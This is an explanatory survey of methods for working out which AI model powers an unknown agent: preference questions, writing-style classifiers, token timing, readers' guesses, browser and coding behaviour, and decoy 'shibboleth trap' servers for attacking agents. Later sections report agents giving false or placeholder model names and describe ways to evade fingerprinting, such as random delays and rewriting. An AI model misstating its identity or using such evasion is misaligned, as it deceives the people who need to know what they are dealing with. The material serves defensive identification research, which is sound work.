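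The answer options matter as much as the question. When asked to choose a classic shape for a board-game token, four models each picked "meeple", a small wooden figure, 20 times out of 20. When that option was removed, GPT-5.6-Luna nearly always chose a knight, Claude-Sonnet-5 a thimble, Gemini-3.7-Flash a cone and Kimi-K2.6 a car. Yan and colleagues had another model search for options to remove from the 30 best questions, showing it only anonymous codes for the options and how often each was chosen. With seven candidate models, the average accuracy of a single question rose from 47.2 to 67.2 per cent.

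### How an answer becomes evidence

Small changes in wording can also create or destroy a useful question. Asked which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa, all four models chose the lion every time. Asked simply to choose one African animal from the same six options, they gave these answers in 20 trials each:

| Model | Zebra | Giraffe | Lion | Elephant | Buffalo or rhino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
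| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 17 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

CAPTA turns such counts into probabilities. If model *m* chose option *o* of question *i* in *c* out of *T* trials, and the question has *J* options, the estimate is

$$\hat{P}_{m,i}(o) = \frac{c + 1}{T + J}$$

Adding the extra 1 is called Laplace smoothing. It gives every option some probability, because an option a model did not choose in 20 trials may still turn up in the twenty-first.

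Suppose an unknown agent answers "giraffe". The estimated probability of that answer is (20 + 1)/(20 + 6) = 21/26 for GPT-5.6-Luna, (2 + 1)/(20 + 6) = 3/26 for Claude-Sonnet-5, and 1/26 each for Gemini and Kimi. GPT is therefore seven times as likely as Claude to give this answer. If these four were the only candidates and equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent runs on GPT would be 21/26, or about 81 per cent.

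Next the agent answers the board-game question with "thimble". Claude chose the thimble in all 20 trials and GPT in none. With "meeple" removed there are again six options, so this answer favours Claude by 21 to 1. Together the two answers favour Claude by 3 to 1. Without smoothing, the second answer would have reduced GPT's probability to zero, and no later answer could have raised it.

CAPTA makes the same calculation over all the answers. It adds logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and names the model with the highest total:

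$$\hat{m} = \arg\max_{m} \sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log \hat{P}_{m,i}(x_{i,t})$$

Here *x*<sub>i,t</sub> is the agent's *t*-th answer to question *i*. The formula treats the candidates as equally likely at the start and the answers as independent once the model is fixed.

### How accurate CAPTA is

With 10 questions and 25 candidates, Yan and colleagues identified the right model 99.0 per cent of the time on average. Claude-Opus-5 needed only one question to reach 99 per cent, while Grok-4.6 needed 21. Most of the difficulty with Grok came from confusion within its own family, since Grok-4.5 was misidentified as Grok-4.6 in 6 per cent of its trials. These figures come from nearly ideal conditions, in which the models were questioned directly and the test and reference answers came from the same collection.

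A second test used four agents: OpenClaw, Hermes, Cline and DeepSeek Harness. Each of them ran on each of seven models and asked a weather service for a forecast, making 28 pairs. Ten answers, which the service can collect in one visit, gave an average accuracy of 94.1 per cent. Thirty answers, or three to each question, gave 99.7 per cent. The average conceals some weak pairs, as these results for 10 and then 30 answers show:

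| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Cline | DeepSeek Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 67.1 → 96.5% | 100 → 100% | 90.0 → 100% | 97.4 → 100% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 78.3 → 99.4% | 88.5 → 100% | 78.3 → 99.1% | 75.2 → 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.2 → 99.8% | 97.0 → 100% | 97.2 → 100% | 97.8 → 100% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 98.5 → 100% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 100% | 99.7 → 100% |

OpenClaw adds a security notice stating that external content is untrusted, and Yan and colleagues think this notice may have changed the models' choices. That would explain why Claude-Sonnet-5 was so much harder to identify in OpenClaw than in Hermes. It does not explain why Qwen-3.8-Flash was hard to identify in all four agents.

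The agent test was easier than the first in that it had seven candidates instead of 25. The researchers also recorded only five answers per question from each pair, then drew random subsets of them a thousand times. The 99.7 per cent figure therefore comes from resampling the same 50 answers per pair, and new sessions might vary more.

Asking for more answers helps when a harness or a task has shifted the model's preferences slightly. In a flight-booking task, for example, MiniMax-M3 switched its choice of museum exhibit from dinosaurs to space, but its other answers usually still identified it. If many preferences shift at once, the formula adds up misleading evidence. This happened when Yan and colleagues put ten questions into a single request but compared the answers with references collected one question at a time. Average accuracy fell from 87.1 per cent after the first ten questions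 to 74.3 per cent after thirty, and at least one model was never identified correctly. With references collected in the same ten-question format, accuracy was 99.9 per cent. The laboratory would have to collect its references in the same format that its ordering system uses to ask the questions.

It would also need the supplier's agent to cooperate. None of the 28 pairs refused. The agents answered without consulting their users when the weather service came as a skill (a package of instructions installed in the agent) that mentioned verification might be necessary. Agents that reached a service directly through its API sometimes needed a user's approval first. The supplier would pay for the tokens its agent used to answer, at most about 14 cents for 30 questions.

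If CAPTA becomes common, agents may refuse the questions or give misleading answers. Yan and colleagues suggest mixing in genuine CAPTCHAs, which an agent must solve to continue. An agent could still solve the CAPTCHAs and choose at random on the other questions.

### When the model is not on the list

In all of CAPTA's tests so far, the right model was among the candidates. With a stranger's agent, the laboratory also needs a rule for rejecting poor matches. AdaptPrint uses the gap between the two best candidates and accepts the first only if

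$$V_{\text{first}} - V_{\text{second}} \ge \tau$$

A larger threshold τ rejects more unlisted models but also more correct matches. Such a rule could also make mistakes with closely related models. If two are on the list, they may score almost equally, and the rule may reject a correct match. If only one is on the list and the agent runs on the other, the listed one may win by a wide margin and be wrongly accepted.

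CAPTA instead sets its threshold from a target rate for rejecting listed models by mistake. Yan and colleagues repeatedly hid some of the 25 models from the list and asked 30 questions. With 20 models listed, 5 hidden and a target of 5 per cent mistaken rejections, CAPTA rejected 89.9 per cent of the hidden models and correctly named 94.7 per cent of the listed ones. With only 5 models listed, and so fewer for a hidden model to resemble, it rejected 97.9 per cent of the hidden ones.

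How far the laboratory can trust a name depends on how many of its visitors run unlisted models. Let *u* be that share, *r* the rejection rate for unlisted models and *k* the rate at which listed models get their correct name. If we ignore confusion among the listed models, the share of wrong names among all the names given is

$$\frac{u(1-r)}{u(1-r) + (1-u)k}$$

If half of 1,000 visitors run unlisted models, about 51 of those 500 receive a name, which is always wrong, and about 474 of the other 500 receive the right one. Roughly 10 per cent of the names are therefore wrong. If nine tenths of the visitors run unlisted models, 91 receive a wrong name and 95 the right one, so 49 per cent of the names are wrong, even though CAPTA's error rates have not changed.

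The table shows what a stricter rule would gain. It gives the results for all three thresholds that Yan and colleagues tested, with 20 models listed. The last two columns are calculated with the formula above.

| Target for mistaken rejections | Unlisted models rejected | Listed models named correctly | Wrong names if half are unlisted | Wrong names if nine tenths are unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
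| 1% | 79.7% | 98.6% | 17% | 65% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 10% | 49% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 89.8% | 6% | 36% |

Even at the strictest setting, more than a third of the names given are wrong when most visitors run unlisted models. These calculations also assume the unlisted models resemble the well-known ones in the test, but a private fine-tuned variant might be easier or harder to reject.

The laboratory can roughly estimate the share of visitors running unlisted models from its own records of how many CAPTA rejects. At the 5 per cent setting, CAPTA would reject about 48 per cent of visitors if half ran unlisted models, and about 81 per cent if nine tenths did. If CAPTA rejected four visitors in five, the laboratory should treat each name it did give as about as likely to be wrong as right. Listing more of the models that visitors use would make the names more reliable. Adding a model takes 50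 answers to each of the 30 questions and costs between $4.50 and $17, but the laboratory needs access to the model to collect the answers.

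## Can a model be recognised from its ordinary messages?

The supplier's agent may decline to answer test questions, and asking them would show the supplier that the laboratory is trying to identify its model. The laboratory can instead work from the offer and the rest of the correspondence. It then can't control the topic or length of a message, or see the instructions that shaped the message, so it has to find habits that persist across topics.

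One way to identify the model behind a message is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled samples to assign a new text to one of several models. The other is to show the message to a language model and ask which model wrote it.

### What a classifier learns

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each model and tested it on another 1,000. It identified the right model 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The method did much worse within one model family. It was right 59.8 per cent of the time among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

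To find out where the signal lay, Sun and colleagues removed parts of the replies and trained a new classifier on what was left.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy with five models |
|---|---|
| Complete replies | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the layout, such as headings, lists and bold type | 73.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

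Most of the signal is in word choice. Even a simple statistical model that used only the frequencies of single words and word pairs reached 85.5 per cent. It relied on phrases like "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the others. All five models date from 2024, and newer versions may have lost these habits. A supplier could easily ban "certainly" from its agent's offers, but controlling how often the agent writes "the" would be much harder.

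These habits partly survive rewriting. Classifiers were 91.4 per cent accurate when another model had paraphrased the replies, 91.8 per cent when it had translated them into Chinese, and 58.1 per cent when it had cut them to one-paragraph summaries. But Sun and colleagues trained these classifiers on replies rewritten in the same way, which the laboratory could do only if it knew how the supplier rewrote its offers.

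Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FDLLM*, tested rewriting as an attack on an already trained classifier, which is closer to the laboratory's situation. They trained the classifier on part of a collection of 90,000 English and Chinese texts from 20 models. Fewer than 7 per cent of attacks that replaced words with synonyms succeeded. Polishing by another model cut the F1 score by 27.3 per cent, and translation by 54.5 per cent. The F1 score combines the share of a model's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions to that model that are correct.

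### New topics, new instructions and new versions

A classifier can score well by learning the topics of its training samples, so a fair test uses different topics. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on replies to one collection of prompts and tested them on replies to three others. With four small open models as candidates, accuracy stayed between 88 and 99 per cent.

Accuracy fell further when the instructions also changed. Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025), in *Invisible Traces*, trained a classifier on the replies of 14 models to 5,000 everyday prompts, using at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text. They tested it on 1,000 simulated applications, with new system prompts and questions suited to each. The classifier identified the model with 70.8 per cent accuracy from one reply and 79.4 per cent from ten. With ten replies, it identified the model's family with accuracy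 ranging from 84 per cent for Mixtral to 100 per cent for Claude and Gemini, so many of its mistakes were between models of the same family.

Fu and colleagues' hardest test used questions that the models answered very similarly, and a model translated the Chinese answers. Their method's average F1 score was only 49.9 per cent, although no competing method did better.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the most systematic comparison, using texts of 90 to 220 words from four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. Ko and colleagues trained the classifiers on news, encyclopedia entries, academic prose and product reviews written by the oldest version in each family. Some tests instead used patents and technical questions and answers, written under a system prompt that gave the model a persona. Other tests used texts from the three newer versions.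 The table compares Sun and colleagues' method with Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, which only has to name the family.

| What was new in the test | Sun and colleagues' method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Neither topic nor version | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Topic and system prompt | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Model version | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Both | 65.3% | 74.3% |

New model versions reduce a classifier's accuracy more than new topics do. A classifier that a laboratory trained last year would be much less reliable on this year's models, even if every supplier had stayed with the same developer.

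ATLAS adapts an open model with seven billion parameters separately to each family's texts. Each adaptation *c*<sub>k</sub> then assigns a probability to every token *y*<sub>t</sub> of the unknown text, given the tokens before it. For every family *k* and rival *j*, ATLAS computes

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c_k)}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c_j)}\right)$$

It combines these ratios into a score for each family and averages the scores over the text. The limit of 1 keeps a few unusual words from deciding the result. If a token is twice as probable under GPT as under Claude, GPT gets 1 and Claude gets 0.5. If another token is a hundred times as probable, GPT still gets 1 and Claude gets 0.01. The second token separates the families about twice as much as the first, whereas with ordinary logarithms it would separate them almost seven times as much. In one comparison, the limit raised accuracy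 on new versions from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent.

All these methods choose from a list of candidates, and they make confident mistakes when the true author is not on it. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok-2, it attributed 82.8 per cent of Grok's replies to ChatGPT. Ko and colleagues tried a rule that rejects a text if none of the adaptations explains it better than the unadapted model does. With only GPT, Claude and Gemini as candidates, the rule rejected 68 per cent of texts from Falcon3 and 75 per cent from Granite, two small open models. A supplier is more likely to use recent models from DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax, but for the seven tested, the rule rejected at most 0.4 per cent of texts, and it assigned 85.2 per cent of Kimi-K2.6's texts to Claude.

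### The time between tokens

How fast a message arrives can also be evidence of its source. A language model produces one token after another, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. The gaps between tokens depend on the model's size and design, the processors it runs on, and how many other requests the host is handling. Some hosts have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together, which makes the tokens arrive in bursts. The timing pattern is therefore specific to a model on a particular host. The same open model may show a different pattern on another host, and heavy traffic can also change it.

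Networks distort this signal in different ways. Suppose the host sends token *t* at time *s*<sub>t</sub>, and the network adds a constant delay *d* and a variable delay *j*<sub>t</sub>. The gap that the laboratory measures is

$$(s_{t+1} + d + j_{t+1}) - (s_t + d + j_t) = (s_{t+1} - s_t) + (j_{t+1} - j_t)$$

The constant delay cancels out, so sending the text through a distant server does not by itself hide the rhythm. Variable delay blurs the individual gaps and the bursts but has little effect on the average speed. In a 300-token reply, the average gap depends only on when the first and last tokens arrive. If variable delay changes the time between them by 60 milliseconds, the average gap changes by only 0.2 milliseconds.

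A relay that collects the tokens before passing them on removes far more of the timing information. If the supplier's server waits for the whole offer and sends it as one message, the laboratory can't measure the gaps between tokens. It can still measure the total response time, but that includes any time the agent spent checking stock or reasoning before it wrote. Most offers between businesses arrive as finished messages, so timing will rarely help the laboratory.

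### Asking a language model who wrote it

The laboratory's agent runs on a language model, so it could read the offer and guess which model wrote it. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models make such guesses. Nine models from five families each answered 100 questions from each of six datasets, which covered mathematics, programming, news summaries, dialogue, elections and moral values. Another model, the reader, saw one question and its answer and chose which family had written the answer from GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and "Cannot Identify".

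Readers did far better on their own family than on others, and many correctly identified more than 90 per cent of its texts. That figure is less impressive than it looks. In a check on the order of the options, GPT readers had an F1 score of 0.34 on GPT texts and at most 0.02 on any other family. If the nine models contributed equally, two ninths of the texts came from GPT. A reader that always answered "GPT" would find all of them but be right only two times in nine, for a score of

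$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{2}{9} \times 1}{\frac{2}{9} + 1} = \frac{4}{11} \approx 0.36$$

The GPT readers therefore scored about as they would have if they had answered "GPT" to nearly everything. Claude readers scored 0.42 on Claude, 0.41 on GPT and 0.26 on Mistral, so they could tell at least some families apart.

Choi and colleagues also found that accuracy was 33.8 per cent for models released before the reader's training cut-off and 14.9 per cent for later ones. Random guessing among the six options would have given 16.7 per cent. They favour the explanation that readers had seen the older models' writing in their training data. But GPT-4o-mini and the two Llama readers had cut-offs in 2023, before any of the targets were released, so they contributed only to the lower figure. Part of the gap may be due to these readers being weaker in general.

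Exact versions were even harder to identify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read code written by four models, all released before its cut-off, and named the exact model in 0 to 26 per cent of cases.

In a test reported in an appendix, the reader talked to the other model for up to three turns. The reader could choose the topics but could not ask directly about identity, so the test was active, though it looked like small talk. Longer conversations helped most readers, but GPT and Claude readers did not improve consistently. Choi and colleagues suggest that later turns may have led these readers to abandon correct first guesses. Readers with stronger reasoning did better than others in the same family.

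Most of these results use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* guesses from separate conversations is right. This measure can make a weak reader look strong. A reader that was right in 4 of its 20 conversations would score 20 per cent with one guess and 96 per cent with ten. The laboratory has to act on one guess and would not know which of ten was correct.

### Does a model know its own writing?

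If models recognised their own writing, the laboratory's agent could at least tell whether its counterpart ran on the same model. The evidence is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models had some ability to do this, and that fine-tuning could greatly improve it. Models that recognised their own text better also tended to prefer it. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition. Their models picked the answer that seemed best, regardless of which model had written it. A model that prefers its own style could therefore appear to recognise its own writing when it is only picking the answer it likes best.

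*Know Thyself?* (2025) reports a clearer failure. Models were asked whether they had written a given text of about 100 or 500 words, and most scored below a baseline of 90 per cent accuracy, which a model would reach by always answering "no" if one text in ten were its own. Most hardly ever answered "yes", and they did worse on the longer texts.

The GPT readers in Choi and colleagues' test claimed almost everything for their own family, while these models claimed almost nothing. Such answers seem to depend heavily on the form of the question. *From Implicit to Explicit* (Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) offers similar evidence. Ackerman and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text, while the version without chat training did poorly. They also found a direction in the model's internal activity that they could adjust to make the model claim or deny having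 written any text.

### The readers of 2026

Newer models are much better at recognising which model wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 developers write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Five readers then named the author of each text without a list of candidates, other samples or web access.

| Reader | Right developer: Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | Right developer: the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
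|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The best models at identifying a text's source no longer depend on recognising their own family. Opus 5.5 correctly named the developer of two models released after it. They also separate AI text from human text well, which matters to a laboratory unsure whether it is writing to an agent or a person. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 per cent of fully AI-generated documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones.

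Readers still have trouble naming models they don't know well. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64 per cent of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same developer instead. The best three readers also attributed at least 89 per cent of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, whose style the two models share. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that the developers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 trained them on Claude's output.

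An answer of "Claude" is therefore much less reliable for the laboratory than it would seem from the 98 per cent. If the laboratory received equal numbers of offers from Claude and Kimi K3, nearly half of the offers that Opus 5.5 attributed to Claude would come from Kimi.

### Why a trained classifier can do better

Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on 10,000 labelled samples of each candidate's writing. A language model given just the text must rely on what it learned in training, where few texts name the model that wrote them and the newest models hardly appear. Anyone with access to a new model can collect samples of its writing on release day and add the model to a classifier. Fu and colleagues added models such as GPT-4.1 using a small number of samples and reached 95 per cent accuracy on them.

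Classifiers and readers also use different evidence. A classifier can add up thousands of small differences in how often common words appear, while a reader's written explanations tend to cite tone and structure, which several models may share. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, a Claude model had summarised a news story. DeepSeek R1 cited the summary's formal, academic phrasing and correctly answered Claude. Llama 3.3 also cited its formality, along with its conciseness, but answered Llama.

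ATLAS uses a far smaller model than any of the 2026 readers, so size is not the obstacle. It compares how probable the actual words are under each family's adaptation. A reader computes only how likely it would be to write those words itself, and its answer to "Who wrote this?" need not reflect those probabilities.

### One short offer

The supplier's offer of forty cases at a discount might be only sixty words long, which would make it a poor sample for either method. Sun and colleagues' classifiers improved with text length up to about 256 tokens, and Ko and colleagues used texts of at least 90 words.

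Longer messages give stronger evidence of which model wrote them. Suppose each word is on average 1.02 times as probable under the true model as under its closest rival, and treat the words as independent. Then 250 words favour the true model by 1.02²⁵⁰, or about 141 to 1, but sixty words favour it by only 3.3 to 1. If half of the sixty are product names, quantities and delivery terms that any model would have copied from the price list, the ratio falls to 1.8 to 1. The supplier may also have written the greeting and closing lines in a template.

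The buyer's agent should expect at most a weak hint about the developer from reading the offer alone. Readers in the study by Desai and colleagues cite markers such as Claude's dry wit or Gemini's piled-up adjectives, but an offer has little room for these. None of these studies tested such short commercial messages, so the high scores for essays and stories don't carry over.

The laboratory could improve its chances by training a classifier on quotations. It would have each candidate model write many of them from the same product list and terms, which would remove the change of topic. ATLAS needed only 1,000 texts per family to reach 80 per cent on new versions. The samples would still be written without the supplier's instructions, and they would leave out any model the laboratory had not thought to include.

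The laboratory could also pool the offer with the supplier's earlier messages. In Bhardwaj and Mishra's test, using ten replies instead of one raised accuracy by less than nine percentage points, because a model that resembles another in one message tends to do so in the next. Adding the answers to LLMmap's test questions raised accuracy to 86.5 per cent, but the laboratory would have to ask those questions. Pooling also works only if one model wrote all the messages, which the laboratory can't assume.

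## What do an agent's actions reveal about its model and software?

The supplier's agent may write very little text. If the laboratory takes quotations through a web portal, the agent opens pages, fills in prices and clicks a button, and the portal records only these actions and their times. Similarly, when an unknown agent attacks a server, the owner's evidence is the requests that arrive and the commands that run.

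These records can still help identify the model, because an agent repeatedly chooses between several reasonable actions. One model might scroll through a whole product page before it clicks, while another goes straight to the search box. The pause before each action can also help, since it includes the time the model takes to read the page and generate its next step. Models also differ in how they recover from errors. *AgentTrace* tells an agent to copy ambiguous strings into a tool call, which then fails, and identifies the model from how it repairs the call.

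The harness also affects the record of an agent's actions, because it determines which actions the model can take, how long a command may run and whether several tool calls run at once. An observer who notices a habit therefore has to work out whether it comes from the model, the harness or the two together.

### Clicks and pauses on a web page

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and choose products on Amazon, with two sets of tasks for each site. Every model worked from screenshots through the same harness, Midscene.js. A script in the pages recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes to the millisecond. The researchers reduced each visit to 41 numbers, such as the average pause between clicks, the depth of scrolling and the share of clicks that landed on links, and trained a classifier on them.

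They report the results as macro F1, the plain average of the *K* models' F1 scores. Here *P*<sub>m</sub> is the share of attributions to model *m* that are correct, and *R*<sub>m</sub> the share of its visits that the classifier finds:

$$F_{1,m} = \frac{2P_mR_m}{P_m+R_m}, \qquad \text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K}F_{1,m}$$

If the classifier finds 90 per cent of Claude's visits, but only 60 per cent of the visits it attributes to Claude are Claude's, its F1 score for Claude is 72 per cent.

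The paper's headline result of "up to 96%" is the score for a single model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions, though the paper describes it in one place as a macro F1 score. The macro F1 score over all 14 models was between 73 and 79 per cent, depending on the tasks, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 66 and 75 per cent. Grouping the models into families raised the overall score by only one to three percentage points, so few of the mistakes were between models in the same family. The classifier did not simply sort models by ability. UI-TARS-1.5-7B answered only 3 per cent of one set of questions correctly, but the classifier identified it with an F1 score of 90 per cent on that set.

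The results were much worse when the test differed from the training data:

| What the classifier faced | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, site and harness | 73–79% |
| New tasks on the same site | 41–56% |
| The other site | 26–30% |
| A new harness (six models) | 10–21% |
| Either of two harnesses, after training on both (six models) | 74–81% |

The last two rows come from a separate experiment with a second harness, Browser Use, which gives the model the page's HTML text as well as screenshots. Guessing at random among six models would score about 17 per cent, so what the classifier learned from one harness was almost useless for the other. Training on both sets of tasks from one site also brought the score for that site back to between 71 and 81 per cent.

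The laboratory could collect training data by sending candidate models through its own portal, but it would have to guess which harness the supplier uses. It would also need a fairly long visit, because the average score was 27 per cent after 10 recorded events, 56 per cent after 50 and 72 per cent after 100.

The classifier can also fail to recognize that a visit came from a model missing from its training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier separated its visits from those of known models. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen visit by the unknown model looks less familiar than one by a known model, so guessing scores 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6. Seed-2.0-Lite, which the classifier identified easily when trained on it, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, meaning that its visits tended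 to look more familiar than those of known models.

### Is the pause the model's or the server's?

The most informative features in the browser study were timing features: how much the pauses varied, the average gap between clicks and the time before the first action. A faster server would shorten these pauses even if the model stayed the same. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore ran three open models on two different serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. A classifier trained on data from one program and tested on data from the other scored 83 to 84 per cent. It still scored 70 to 73 per cent without the timing features, so the actions themselves also help identify the model.

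The experiment did not vary the processors or their location. In the main test, most of the open models ran on the researchers' own machines, while the commercial models ran on outside services. Some of the timing that seems characteristic of GPT-5.4 may therefore come from the computers that served it.

An operator can add random delays between an agent's actions. Such delays sharply reduced the scores of a classifier trained on ordinary visits. Retraining it on delayed visits largely restored the scores, because it relied more on where the agent clicked and which keys it pressed. In a test with four models, instructing the agents to follow a standard browsing procedure lowered the score from 92 to 44 per cent, and retraining raised it to 96 per cent. The laboratory could retrain in this way only if it knew or guessed what the supplier had changed.

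### Coding tasks that leave room for choice

An observer who can give the agent work to do can choose tasks that bring out differences between models. Wang and colleagues did this with coding agents. They ran the harness on their own computer, where they could record every command and file change, while a remote service supplied the model. Each of their three small programming tasks comes in two versions:

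| Task | Ordinary version | Changed version | Behaviour of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a function that mishandles blank text | The prompt does not mention testing | The prompt requires a test run and a report | Whether the agent checks its work, and how |
| Fix a function that recognises even numbers | The tests run normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error | Whether the agent retries at once or investigates |
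| Make user names lower-case, following a specification | The tests agree with the specification | One test contradicts the specification | Whether the agent follows the specification or satisfies the test |

Several models may produce the same correct program but take different steps to get there. In one round of the blank-text task, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing it, then replied. MiniMax M3 searched for other uses of the function and ran the tests, although the prompt had not asked for either.

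The six runs form one sample, which Wang and colleagues convert into 272 numbers. Some describe a decision in a particular run, such as whether the agent tested its last edit, and others give the average and spread of a behaviour over all six runs. The method then compares the sample with 15 reference samples per model, collected in the same harness, and gives less weight to differences that also occur between repeated runs of one model.

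| Harness | Right model out of 24 | Listed models accepted and named correctly | Unlisted models wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 75.8% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 70.8% | 11.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 73.0% | 12.3% |

In the same three harnesses, LLMmap's eight questions identified the right model in only 45 to 57 per cent of cases.

The last two columns come from the open-set test, which used 16 listed models and four unlisted ones from the same families. If half of all agents ran on such unlisted models, 14 to 17 per cent of the accepted names would be wrong, not counting cases where one listed model was mistaken for another.

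Identification depends on many habits. In a typical correct identification, it took 25 to 31 groups of related features to account for 80 per cent of the evidence. Removing the task with the contradictory test reduced accuracy the most, by about seven percentage points.

The method suits a company that buys a coding service and runs the harness itself. The laboratory can't give the supplier's sales agent a program to repair and doesn't know which harness the agent uses. Wang and colleagues have not tested their method on unknown harnesses.

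### Decoys that require an intruder to write

An intruder's agent won't accept test tasks from its target. Investigators sometimes identify such an agent from files the attacker carelessly exposed, but most defenders have only their own server's records. They can, however, control what the intruder finds on that server. Pasquini and colleagues use this control in decoy services they call shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which the way people pronounced "shibboleth" revealed where they came from.

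A trap consists of gates, points at which the agent must supply some input to continue. A gate *g* is useful if different configurations *c* and *c′*, meaning combinations of model and harness, tend to supply different inputs. Pasquini and colleagues define its discriminative power as the expected total variation distance between those inputs:

$$\delta(g)=\mathbb{E}_{c\neq c'}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(g(A_c),g(A_{c'})\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|$$

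Here *g*(*A*<sub>c</sub>) is the probability distribution of the inputs that configuration *c* supplies. The distance is 0 if two configurations supply the same inputs equally often and 1 if their inputs never overlap.

In response to CAPTA's question about African animals, GPT-5.6-Luna chose the giraffe in all 20 trials, while Claude-Sonnet-5 chose it twice and the elephant 18 times. The total variation distance between the two models' answers is ½(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.9. An observer who knew these frequencies and thought the two models equally likely could identify the right one from a single answer 95 per cent of the time. For a home page request, the distance is close to 0 because nearly every agent sends the same thing. Free text leaves far more room for agents to differ.

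One trap is an MCP server with a tool that returns login details for electricity substations. To get them, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It opens a session and names the model on which it would serve sampling requests. Sampling is optional in MCP, but the trap makes it compulsory and adds a field for the model.
2. If it gives a malformed name, a placeholder or a well-known false name, the server refuses and restates the requirement. The server never shows an example of a valid name, because agents would copy it.
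3. It asks for the login details and receives requests for an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change.
4. Once the server has accepted the last text, it releases the login details.

A second trap imitates an office that approves technical changes and communicates through A2A. Its Agent Card requires every message to name the model and harness that produced it, and approval again depends on written text. A third trap is a decoy server reached through the remote-login protocol SSH. It asks for the model and harness names but collects no prose.

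Agents rarely object to the MCP trap because it looks like ordinary bureaucracy. Pasquini and colleagues compared it with a prompt injection that asked the agent to report its model. Agents gave their true model name in 14 of 15 runs with the trap and in none of 30 with the injection. In the runs the researchers reviewed for suspicion, every agent recognised the injected text as an attack on itself, and more than half concluded that the server was a trap.

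### How often the declared names are true

Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models on seven kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities or collecting passwords. The agents named the model that was running in 49 per cent of their declarations. Another 25 per cent were placeholders, 18 per cent were names of retired models, and most of the rest named only a company. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at least once to be an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

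Counting how often each name is declared gives too much weight to agents that made many attempts. In one run, Grok-4.6 tried to open a session 123 times, using 41 different names written in 69 ways, and gave its true name only once. In 89 per cent of runs, the agent gave its true name at least once. The researchers therefore take the first name that has the right format and is not on a list of common false answers. This rule was right in 89 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent for taking the first name given.

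That is far better than the 8 per cent of exact answers that Yan and colleagues got by asking models directly. The harness probably explains much of the difference. Several agents gave their names in the format that the model-routing service OpenRouter uses, such as "openrouter/moonshotai/kimi-k3", which suggests they found the name in their instructions or settings. Pasquini and colleagues did not test this explanation.

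If there is no valid declaration, the method analyzes the agent's writing. It counts sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection, and compares the average with a stored average for each model. Adding a model requires a few sample attacks but no retraining. More complex methods, including embeddings, did no better.

| Trap | Declared name only | Text only | Combined |
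|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 36–45% | 90–91% |
| A2A change office | 90% | 51–54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | none collected | not applicable |

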